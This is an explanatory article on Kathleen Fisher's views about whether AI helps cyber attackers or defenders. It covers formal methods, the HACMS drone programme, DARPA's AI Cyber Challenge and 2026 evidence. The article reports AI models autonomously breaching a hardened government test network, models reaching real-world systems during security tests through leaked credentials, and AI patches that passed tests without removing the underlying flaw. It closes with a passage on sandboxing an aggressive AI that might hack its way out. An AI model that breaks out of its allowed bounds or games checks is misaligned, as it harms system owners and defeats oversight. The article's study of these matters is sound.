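# Kathleen Fisher's public views on AI in cyber offense and defense

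## Who is Kathleen Fisher, and where has she spoken about AI and hacking?

Kathleen Fisher is a US computer scientist who has led the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, since February 2026. She thinks that AI makes every kind of attacker more capable, from beginners to government hacking teams, but that it could also make software far harder to attack. She believes which effect prevails depends mostly on whether society decides to use the tools it has.

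Kathleen Fisher wrote her doctoral thesis at Stanford on type systems, the rules that stop a program from mixing up different kinds of data, according to her Hertz Foundation biography, *Kathleen Fisher, PhD*. She then went to AT&T's research laboratory. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), an interview the agency published itself, she recalled doing research for its own sake at university and learning at AT&T to ask what a result would change in the real world. Her remarks on security often return to that question, and her usual complaint is that good methods exist but few companies use them.

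Fisher first worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, from 2011 to 2014. There she created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build vehicles with formally verified software. She chaired the computer science department at Tufts University from 2016 to 2021. In October 2021 she returned to DARPA as deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, and became director in April 2022. By ARIA's count, she oversaw more than 50 programmes and a $500 million portfolio. During those years DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws in software. She then directed the Cybersecurity Initiative at RAND, a US policy research institute. ARIA announced her appointment on 19 November 2025.

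Press accounts differ slightly on these dates. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) described her as chair of computer science at Tufts, but according to the Hertz Foundation she left that post in 2021. Times Higher Education later reported that she spent seven years at DARPA as a "programme director". Her two periods there total about seven years, but for most of the second she ran a whole office.

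### What she has said in public

Her comments on AI and hacking come down to two interviews from her time at DARPA, one much longer one from December 2025, and some scattered remarks. In order, as far as the dates allow:

- Early August 2024. Sean Martin and Marco Ciappelli interviewed her for ITSPmagazine's *AI Summit Keynote* (2024), a podcast episode previewing the talk she was to give on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. She described HACMS and AIxCC and explained why she thinks good defences spread slowly. Software made the transcript (HACMS comes out as "hackums"), so its exact wording deserves some caution.
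- After the AIxCC semi-final of August 2024. Darktrace's *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'* is an undated interview on the website of a company that sells AI security products. Her quotations are short and Darktrace's writers supply the rest. She objected to "learned helplessness", the belief that software is bound to be vulnerable, and said of building it better that "we are just choosing not to at this point".
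- Undated, from her second period at DARPA. Fisher gave two brief comments to GovCon Wire, a news site about US government contracting. In GovCon Wire's *DARPA Wants to ‘Build AI Systems We Can Trust’* she listed finding and fixing bugs among the promises of AI. In GovCon Wire's *DARPA’s Kathleen Fisher On The Promise and Pitfalls of AI* she was more cautious, and suggested that generative AI might need further research before governments and armed forces could trust it.
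- 24 December 2025. Nathan Labenz interviewed her together with Byron Cook, a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon, for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. The conversation lasts more than an hour and a half and is her fullest statement.
- 29 May 2026. In the interview with ARIA she named Safeguarded AI, an agency programme that tries to join AI to mathematical proof, as one close to her own background. She said almost nothing about hacking.
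- Summer 2026. London Tech Week's *Kathleen Fisher* lists a session on 9 June about turning British science into practical results, and SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher* has her among that festival's speakers. Hannah Prevett interviewed her before a live audience for The Times' *ARIA's Kathleen Fisher on AI in business, risk-taking and the future*. The newspaper billed this as her first major interview in the job, and its summary is about start-ups, investment and AI in the workplace.
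- 8 September 2026. She gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. As Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported it, peers pressed her on ARIA's American partners, and she also discussed how unevenly research money is spread across the UK.

Fisher's public record on AI and hacking is thin for somebody with her standing in the field. Most of it is unscripted talk, in which people round numbers and simplify definitions. SC Media's *Kathleen Fisher* credits her as a co-author of a paper on threats from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but a paper with several authors is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

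The settings matter too. In 2024 she was a DARPA official promoting a DARPA contest. In December 2025 she was interviewed with Cook, whose employer sells some of the products they discussed. Cook supplied most of the technical detail on how AI finds proofs, while Fisher said more about attackers and incentives, and it is easy to credit one with the other's claims. The bigger gap is that we learn almost nothing from her 2026 appearances about what AI did to hacking that year.

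In the Black Hat preview, Fisher explained to ITSPmagazine why she puts so much weight on society's choices. She said that after HACMS, DARPA ran perhaps eight or nine more programmes on related methods and got parts of the technology into particular military systems. But the technology was not widely adopted, except perhaps at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

She suspected that adoption was slow for lack of a persuasive demonstration, and compared two episodes in car security. Academic researchers had shown in a laboratory that they could break into a car remotely. Later, other people did it on a highway with a reporter, *Wired* ran a picture of a Jeep in a ditch, and recalls followed. She said the second episode added nothing scientifically but in some sense had more impact. She also wondered aloud, strictly as a thought experiment, about doing something similar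 with a mothballed aeroplane. Cost or a shortage of skilled people might explain the slow adoption just as well.

### From type checking to full proof

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use. On The Cognitive Revolution, Fisher compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. She wants the doors shut and locked, but she does not ask for a house that nobody could ever break into, since an owner who lost the keys would have to buy a new one. Darktrace also quotes her as saying, "There's no such thing as perfect security".

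The locks she has in mind are mostly formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a stated property, with a machine checking the reasoning. Engineers first need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must or must not do. For example, it might require that a vehicle's control computer accept no message from outside unless the sender has proved its identity. Engineers then need a proof, a finite chain of steps that leads from the program's text to that statement. Each step must follow one of a small number of accepted rules, such as "if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true."

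Testing shows how a program behaves on some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. That matters in security because attackers look for the inputs that no tester thought of.

Fisher describes formal methods as a range. At the easy end she puts something that many programmers use without knowing it belongs there: the type checker in Java, a widely used programming language. Take these three lines:

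```java
int price = 40;
String label = "forty";
int total = price * label;
```

The last line multiplies a number by a piece of text, which is a type error. Java's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects it before anybody can use the program. Fisher's own example of a type error is adding an integer to a function. The programmer has to know the rules for combining types, and the compiler proves that the program follows them. Fisher points out that programmers can get around this check with a type cast, an instruction to treat a value as if it had another type.

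She also calls type safety "a pretty weak guarantee". If the last line read `price * 2` for a customer who had bought three items, the program would pass the type check and still produce the wrong bill.

Memory safety is another property on her list, and she calls it very useful for not getting hacked. It guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory in ways its language forbids. C, an older language that still runs a great deal of basic software, lacks it:

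```c
int seats[3] = {10, 20, 30};
int i = read_number();
seats[i] = 99;
```

Here `read_number` stands for any function that takes a number from the user. The array has three places, which C numbers 0, 1 and 2. If the user enters 3, C doesn't require the program to stop, and the last line may write 99 over whatever is next in memory, which might be another variable or the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who can choose both the position and the value may be able to take control. In Java, the equivalent program would check the position and halt with an error.

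Fisher explains the idea more loosely, saying that if a program stores an integer, it should get an integer back, not find that it has turned into a function. This describes some of the worst attacks, but memory safety is broader, since reading neighbouring data without changing it is also a violation. She also counts the memory safety of JavaScript, the main language of web pages, as a formal-methods kind of guarantee. This is a generous use of the term because, as she says, JavaScript's interpreter enforces the rule, and it does so while the program runs, so the programmer gets the protection without proving anything.

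Full functional correctness, which means a proof that the code does exactly what a complete specification requires, is at the hard end of the range. Fisher's example is CompCert, a compiler for C. A bug in a compiler can turn correct source code into a program that misbehaves. CompCert's developers proved that the assembly code it produces (the low-level instructions for the processor) has the same meaning as the C source code. They used an interactive theorem prover, in which people construct the argument and the machine checks each step. Fisher says this kind of work takes "PhD-level smarts".

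CompCert's theorem is strong, but it covers only the translation of C programs that follow the rules of the language. If a programmer compiled the three lines of C above with CompCert, the program would still have a memory error.

The theorem also depends on assumptions. Fisher recalled that the original version made incorrect assumptions about the parser, which reads the source text, and that the developers later fixed this. The original also handled only programs that do one thing at a time, because its developers had aircraft software in mind. Cook added that such a proof assumes the processor behaves as its published instruction set describes.

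Specifications can also go wrong in a more ordinary way, by failing to capture what people meant. Cook gave the example of a common compliance rule that all data "at rest" must be encrypted. Somebody has to decide which methods count as encryption, since a code from a cereal-box toy presumably does not, and whether data that circles a network endlessly without reaching a disk is "at rest". In his experience, settling questions like these is by far the hardest part of the job.

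Many techniques fall between Java's type checker and CompCert in strength and effort, and Fisher regards all of them as useful. She says choosing how much to prove about which piece of software is "part of the art". The strongest proofs can take a lot of work. She estimated that seL4, a small piece of system software that keeps the parts of a computer from interfering with one another, has about 10,000 lines of C and a proof of about 100,000 lines. Cook guessed that the ratio was closer to one to one for a recent Amazon system with a similar purpose, though he had not looked in detail. Fisher thought the effort on seL4 was worthwhile because engineers can build it into many different systems.

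## Does she think AI helps attackers or defenders more?

Fisher thinks AI helps both sides, but that attackers gain first because the software already in use is full of flaws. She thinks defenders could do better later by using the same technology to make software less vulnerable. She gives no date because she thinks the timing depends on when people decide to do the work.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz suggested that AI might make unskilled hackers more capable, invent attacks that nobody had thought of, or let hackers go after many targets at once. Fisher replied that "sadly, it's all of the above".

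Fisher said AI helps attackers at every stage of an attack, including choosing a target, finding a way in and moving through the network. Security specialists call this sequence the kill chain. She said AI also helps attackers at every level of skill, from "script kiddies" (beginners who run other people's tools) through ransomware gangs to government hackers, and lets them work at larger scale and in parallel.

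Her evidence about the most skilled people was an anecdote, without figures. Some of her colleagues are reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions without its source code. She ranks them among the best in the world, and said they were shocked at how much AI tools helped them and how much the tools could do alone. The anecdote still has some weight, because one might expect AI to help such skilled experts least. But defenders need reverse engineering too, for example to analyze malicious software, so the anecdote doesn't show which side gains more.

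She expects attackers to gain first because they can use AI to find and exploit flaws in software that people already run. A defender who finds the same flaw has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it.

Cook agreed with her but offered what he called a slightly more optimistic take. Fisher broke in to say that AI "also helps the defender". Cook said that companies using AI agents are starting to write down exactly what their systems must never do. After a security failure, he said, they can add a rule and check later code against it, so each incident does more to improve future systems. He stressed that he was talking about the future.

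### Motivation and the Year 2000 repairs

Labenz asked how long it might take to fix about 60 years' worth of software. Fisher called this "a question of motivation more than a question for technology". She cited AIxCC, Google's CodeMender and a similar OpenAI project as signs that AI could work quickly and on a large scale to find and fix bugs or rewrite code to a higher standard. She also said AI was improving so fast that its present ability was the worst it would ever be.

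Fisher doubted that anyone would act. She said that cyberattacks had been getting more severe for perhaps 20 years, that society had behaved like a frog in slowly heating water, and that she didn't know when people would be motivated enough.

In her earlier interview with Darktrace, she gave a reason for the delay: "We're not properly accounting for the full cost of not fixing these cyber vulnerabilities." She pointed to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted flights, medical appointments and payments around the world, and said an attacker inside those systems could cause the same disruption on purpose. Passengers and patients bear much of the harm from such a failure, so the software maker has less reason to prevent it. Darktrace also quotes Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who said developers had for decades been "insulated from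 responsibility for defects in their products". Fisher's "motivation" therefore seems to be largely about incentives.

She told Labenz that more frequent attacks would probably supply the motivation. This is hard to reconcile with the frog analogy. If 20 years of worsening attacks haven't been enough, it's unclear why future attacks would be, unless they are much worse or come much faster.

Fisher's hopeful precedent is the work to fix software before the year 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a program calculating the age of somebody born in 1960 would get 39 in 1999 and minus 60 in 2000. She says society mobilised and fixed the bugs, so there was no huge problem when the date arrived.

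The episode supports the modest claim that organisations can search and repair enormous amounts of old code when they are worried enough. But they had unusually good reasons to worry. Everybody knew the deadline, and nobody could move it. They also knew the fault, so a company could look for dates in its code, set a test machine's clock forward and see what broke. A company that did nothing risked having its own payroll fail.

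Security flaws have many causes and no deadline for fixing them, and attackers look for whatever the repairs missed. A company can neglect flaws for years and, with luck, come to no harm. Programmers also keep writing new code, so the work has no natural end. This helps explain why society has been slow to act, as Fisher says, but it also makes a Y2K-style mobilisation less likely. The Y2K comparison works better for a single class of bugs, such as memory errors, where engineers at least know what they are trying to eliminate.

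### What AIxCC showed

AIxCC, DARPA's contest for AI systems that find and patch software flaws, is Fisher's main evidence that defenders have the tools. It began in 2023 with $29.5 million in prizes. According to Darktrace, the organisers gave every team the same set of flawed programs, based on real open-source projects that matter to infrastructure or national security.

Nearly 40 teams took part in the semi-final in August 2024. Seven qualified for the final, and each received $2 million to develop its system further. DARPA held the event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, on a stage built to look like a city. Fisher said she wanted visitors to have a "visceral appreciation" of what an attack on infrastructure could do. This fits her belief that good methods spread slowly because they lack a vivid demonstration.

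By DARPA's count, the seven systems in the August 2025 final found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

This is good evidence that machines can cheaply find and repair flaws in code they haven't seen before. It's weaker evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because a system that finds flaws in order to patch them would also help an attacker, and the contest didn't test whether busy organisations would check and install the patches.

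The patches themselves may also be unreliable. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes research that began in May 2026 at the password company 1Password. The researchers asked two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's proper behaviour unchanged. Both models had a low success rate, and some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Six hard cases are a small sample, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. Still, the result suggests that in mid-2026 the obstacle was partly technical, and that Fisher was a little too quick to treat the tools as ready.

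### The evidence from 2026

The best test of AI's ability to attack came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder network that two OpenAI models broke into without human help.

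AISI had followed many recommended practices in building Zero Energy and had deliberately left no way in. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network belonged to a fictional research company and had separate areas for corporate work, management and research. The models started with a connection to the network but no account. AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the scrambled, stored form of the research area's administrator password. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier test networks.

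Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

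Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI intended, and one of Windows' stronger password protections was off for technical reasons. No human or AI defender responded to the intrusion, so the test doesn't show how the same models would fare against defenders who also used AI. But Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

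Even with these caveats, the test strongly supports the first half of Fisher's answer. If anything, she was too cautious, since in December 2025 she talked mostly about AI making human attackers better and mentioned only in passing what the tools could do alone. Her point about working in parallel also looks stronger at $168 an attempt.

Reports of real attacks took longer to change. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses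 involved were new. Attackers were using cheap AI models and hacking software originally meant for testing defences, and AI was making them faster and more persistent.

This is close to what one would expect if, as Fisher says, most software has its doors and windows open. But some weaknesses have nothing to do with bugs in code. Fisher had warned Labenz that an AI agent might "run amok", and in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. In a September article, Martin says that in most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details. A proof that a program is correct won't stop somebody from logging in with a leaked password. Fisher says hardware and people are also part of the problem, though she thinks software offers the best chance of quick improvement.

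### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed, in its blog post *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

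Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic passed on to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 4,866 such flaws besides the 217 fixed. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives a fix rate of 0.6%, but that is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody has checked most of the findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 candidates, of which Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000.

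The ledger also misses a lot of repair work, because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Big software projects can fix flaws quickly. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that more than a thousand had been fixed in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The gap is probably widest in smaller projects with few or no paid staff.

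Attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws so far. By early November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of all those published in 2026. It identified only two that attackers had exploited, though this count covers only published flaws and attacks that somebody noticed.

The figure hardest to reconcile with Fisher's argument is the 6,000 findings that Anthropic had managed to review. Anthropic has money, strong models and a strong incentive to make Glasswing succeed, but it still can't check findings as fast as its models produce them. This is partly a choice, since it could hire more reviewers, but even a motivated organization can run short of skilled people.

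### Do defenders have it harder?

Other writers on AI and hacking have reached different conclusions. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, thinks attackers may gain more from AI. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, thinks AI favours defence. The US National Academies expect risk to rise first and think security can improve later. Fisher's view is closest to that of the National Academies, though she puts more weight on whether anyone chooses to make the later improvement happen.

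Events in 2026 partly support each of them. Record patching is a gain for defence, and Horne said AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that problems of attack are technical and problems of defence are political. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a machine can try another one, but a hospital whose own agent shuts down the wrong machine can harm its patients, so its managers will want approvals and tests first.

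A related objection is that many organisations lack the staff and modern systems to adopt new defences. Fisher's emphasis on motivation partly answers this, because shortages often follow from earlier spending decisions. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Fisher also told Darktrace that many infrastructure sectors are badly underfunded, and that tools that fix problems as well as find them would help. If a supplier repairs a product once and sends the repair to every customer, a small water company needs much less expertise of its own.

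Her answer works less well for old equipment. Darktrace says some utilities run software that is too difficult to patch or that its makers no longer support. A water company in that position may understand the danger and still need years to replace its control systems. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are also short of time, and VulnCheck says Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 published reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

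## Why does she want to remove whole classes of bugs instead of patching them one by one?

A patch fixes one flaw in one program, so Fisher prefers programming languages and tools that eliminate every flaw of the same kind, including those nobody has found yet. She still wants people to find and patch flaws in old software, because nobody can replace all of it soon. Her main evidence is HACMS, the DARPA programme she created. Professional hackers easily took over a small drone and a military helicopter at the start of the programme, but couldn't do it again after researchers rebuilt the critical software.

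The "learned helplessness" she described to Darktrace is partly a habit of waiting for the next attack. On The Cognitive Revolution she named some alternatives, which she compared to closing and locking the doors and windows of a house. Programmers can use a memory-safe language, check every input before acting on it, and use a parser generator instead of writing parsers by hand. A parser turns incoming data into something a program can use, and a parser generator writes the parser's code from a precise description of the permitted format. According to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, faulty parsers account for a significant share of successful attacks.

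Fisher said these habits make certain attacks much less likely, and that attackers may then go after others instead. That gives a single company good reason to adopt the habits, but society gains much less if attackers just switch targets.

Patches also do nothing until somebody installs them. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) quoted an official's figure that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a patch after its release. Rewritten software has to be installed too, but it should need fewer repairs afterwards.

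### One mistake, patched and prevented

Suppose a drone's software stores a pilot's name and a route code, with eight bytes of memory for each:

```c
void set_pilot(char *input) {
    char name[8];
    strcpy(name, input);
}

void set_route(char *input) {
    char code[8];
    strcpy(code, input);
}
```

The C function `strcpy` copies text until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end, and it never checks whether the text fits. Seven letters and the zero fit. Anything longer spills into neighbouring memory, which is a buffer overflow. If somebody reports the flaw in `set_pilot`, a programmer can patch it by adding a line before the copy:

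```c
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof name) return;
```

The function now rejects long names. But `set_route` has the same flaw, and so may a function that somebody writes next week. Here is `set_route` in Rust, a memory-safe language:

```rust
fn set_route(input: &[u8]) {
    let mut code = [0u8; 8];
    code[..input.len()].copy_from_slice(input);
}
```

If the programmer forgets the length check again, but in Rust, a nine-byte input stops the program before it writes anything outside the array. The compiler catches some mistakes before the program can run. For example, it won't build a program containing `code[8] = 0`, because that refers to a ninth place in the array, which doesn't exist.

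An attacker may still be able to crash the program, which can do harm, especially in a drone. A wrong route code of the right length will also get through, and Rust lets programmers bypass some of its protections in sections they mark as "unsafe". But in every function, a mistake that might have given an attacker control now usually causes a crash instead, even if nobody has found the mistake.

Programmers have had a long time to fix this class of bug by patching. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes a worm that used an overflow to disrupt the early internet in 1988. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives later examples. In 2011 researchers took over a car through a `strcpy` bug in its Bluetooth system, and also with a song that overflowed a buffer in its CD player. In 2014 other researchers found Heartbleed, a missing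 length check that let attackers read secret keys from computers running a popular encryption library.

### HACMS: the first break-ins

HACMS tested whether formal methods could protect a whole vehicle, using an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a self-flying helicopter with room for two pilots. The researchers tried out their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The project covering these two aircraft cost $18 million, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4.

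DARPA first gave a red team, experts hired to attack the vehicles, six weeks with the unmodified versions and their documentation and source code. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The team could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018). Fisher recalled that nobody was surprised about the quadcopter, but Boeing's engineers were quite surprised about the helicopter.

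### How the researchers rebuilt the software

In the first phase the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a new language that produces memory-safe C. They also wrote the format of messages from the ground as a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid message. A toy version might look like this:

```text
message = signature command
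command = "HOLD" | "LAND" | "CLIMB" metres
metres  = whole number from 1 to 500
```

A parser that follows these rules rejects "CLIMB 9000" and anything else outside the grammar, so programmers don't have to think of each bad message and write a check for it.

Fisher and colleagues report that by the end of this phase, the researchers had proved that the quadcopter was memory safe, would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team spent another six weeks on it and couldn't break in wirelessly.

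The second phase dealt with a more realistic problem, since few organisations can replace all the software in a vehicle. Both aircraft now had two computers, one to keep the vehicle in the air and a mission computer to handle communications and flight plans. The mission computer ran the seL4 kernel, which divided it into partitions. One held the verified communications code, and another held ordinary camera software running on Linux, which the researchers expected to have flaws.

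The researchers also modelled the whole system in a language for describing architectures, and used the model to reason about which messages could get through. Simplified, the argument has three steps:

1. seL4 lets programs in different partitions communicate only through channels that the designers have set up.
2. The only channel from the ground to the mission software goes through a component that decrypts each message and checks who sent it.
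3. That component discards any message that fails the check.

Therefore, only authenticated, encrypted messages reach mission control. Fisher describes this as proving a property of the whole system. Klein and colleagues are more cautious. They had machine-checked proofs about the kernel and much of its configuration, but say the link to the high-level security analysis "remains informal". In their example, they also assume that the encryption is strong and correctly written.

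### Attacks from inside the camera

The red team again failed to break in from outside, so the researchers gave it full administrator rights in the camera's partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded there. The team could run any code but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. When it attacked the quadcopter during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but everything the vehicle needed to fly kept working.

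In the second phase, the team attacked the helicopter on the ground. In the third, it attacked in the air with people on board, using rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. Fisher said the team kept crashing its own partition and the rest of the system kept restarting it. The pilots couldn't tell they were flying the modified version. She and DARPA mention two test pilots, but Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot who never touched the controls.

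Fisher told Labenz that the flight was mostly for show, because the people in the programme already knew it would be fine. The ground tests are better evidence, because the attackers had weeks to work, all the source code and a foothold inside the machine. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the attackers had also sat in on design meetings.

Accounts of the dates conflict. Fisher said HACMS ran from 2011 to 2016, but Trustworthy Systems dates its official start to August 2012 and its final demonstration to April 2017. ARIA puts the piloted flight in 2014, which is almost certainly too early. Defense One's *Pentagon To Launch Hacker Proof Helicopter Drone By 2018* (2015) reported that March that programmers were still rewriting the helicopter's software. The helicopter first flew with seL4 that July. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) describes an attack in summer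 2015 by hackers who already had access to one part of the system, which fits the ground test. Klein and colleagues date the in-flight attack to February 2017. ARIA may have confused the piloted flight with DARPA's unveiling of a secured drone in May 2014, which the University of Washington's *DARPA unveils hack-proof drone based on UW, UCSD research* (2014) recorded.

Fisher started the programme and ran it through the early quadcopter work. She left DARPA in 2014, and her co-authors John Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed the later stages.

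In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker convention and invited anyone to break into it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Fisher sees this as a sign that the techniques last. The result is weaker evidence than the red team's failure, because convention visitors had less time and less reason to try hard, and DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's flight.

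### What HACMS leaves open

In AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, Fisher claimed that systems like those in HACMS are "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks". The HACMS results support this claim, which is much narrower than the "hack-proof" of the headlines.

The researchers assumed the hardware worked correctly and, until the last phase, that attackers had no physical access. They concentrated on remote attacks because a hacker can launch those against many vehicles at once. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving, and seL4's proofs don't cover timing channels, which leak secrets through how long operations take. Fisher thinks somebody could probably still hack the quadcopter through its hardware. She also pointed out that throwing a rock at a helicopter's rotors may now be a bigger danger than attacking its software.

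Isolating a program doesn't make it trustworthy, either. Fisher said that an analysis had found the camera partition unimportant for security. But the helicopter could use its camera to lock on to a place and circle it, so false camera data might send it astray even if an attacker never got out of the partition. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, one of the firms involved, said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), "So the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself." The engineers therefore had the mission software check the camera's data, and added a verified "geofence" that keeps the helicopter inside a set area whatever the other software does.

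HACMS also had a fairly convenient subject, because an aircraft's mission computer has a limited set of jobs that engineers can separate clearly. Klein and colleagues say their approach is less useful when a system's structure changes as it runs, or when security depends on many large components all behaving correctly. A hospital's billing system probably has both problems.

### The cost of a full proof

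According to Fisher's 2017 paper, seL4's proof has 480,000 lines and covers about 10,000 lines of C. It is nearly five times as long as she estimated on the podcast. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving its tools. The National Academies say the proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to more than a million as the team has proved more about the kernel.

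If proof effort grew in proportion to the code, a program of a million lines would need 1,100 person-years of proof. The verified compiler CompCert took only three person-years, partly because its developers could state much more briefly what a correct compiler does. But Fisher and her colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

Their answer is to prove very little and to choose carefully what to prove. Engineers can reuse a verified kernel in many products and put unverified code in partitions around it. They can protect the rest with tools that take less effort to use but prove less. At Facebook, for example, a tool called Infer checked each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes. It could rule out only a few kinds of bug, but it kept those out of the finished product. Fisher also expects AI to change how much effort these methods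 take.

### Why she ran a bug-finding contest anyway

AIxCC, the DARPA contest, rewarded finding and patching bugs, which is work Fisher would like to make less necessary. When she explained the contest's focus on patching to Darktrace, she cited "the massive technical debt that we have accrued", meaning the old code whose flaws people have put off fixing. That code needs patches until somebody rewrites it.

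Finding bugs first also reduces the work of proving a program correct. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to test for obvious bugs before they try to verify anything, since nobody can prove that a faulty program is correct.

Labenz asked whether a thorough rewrite could eventually make AI bug-hunters unnecessary. Fisher said she would keep them as "belt and suspenders", though they might not find bugs very often. She thought that if society went "all in" on fixing software, hardware and people could become the source of almost all vulnerabilities "in the not too distant future".

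### Would it have stopped the Change Healthcare attack?

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, and disrupted nearly half of all US health care transactions. According to RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026), the attack cost the company's owner, UnitedHealth Group, over $2.8 billion and exposed the data of 190 million people. The cause was a remote access portal that required only a password.

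Neither a memory-safe language nor a proof that the portal worked as designed would have helped. Fisher's 2017 paper lists weak passwords, bad configuration and careless users among the things designers must worry about, but says it deals only with mistakes in code. Her forecast that people will be one of the main remaining weaknesses also allows for attacks like this one.

Formal methods can help somewhat with configuration. Cook described Amazon tools that let customers check their access rules by automated proof, and a company could use something similar to require a second identity check on every portal. But someone has to write that rule and apply it to every portal, including forgotten ones. Partitions like those in HACMS might also limit what an intruder can reach, unless the stolen account has permission to reach everything. A company with an unprotected portal should turn on the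 second check first, because doing so is much cheaper than rewriting software.

### Confining an aggressive AI

Labenz also asked whether these methods could stop an AI from hacking its way out of a closed system. Cook answered first and cautioned that people tend to use up each gain in safety by pushing harder, much as they drive faster in safer cars. A company he once worked for had moved some software out of a protected area because certain games ran too slowly, and lost the protection. Fisher said she agreed completely, and that formal methods would help if people were "100% focused on sandboxing a super aggressive AI".

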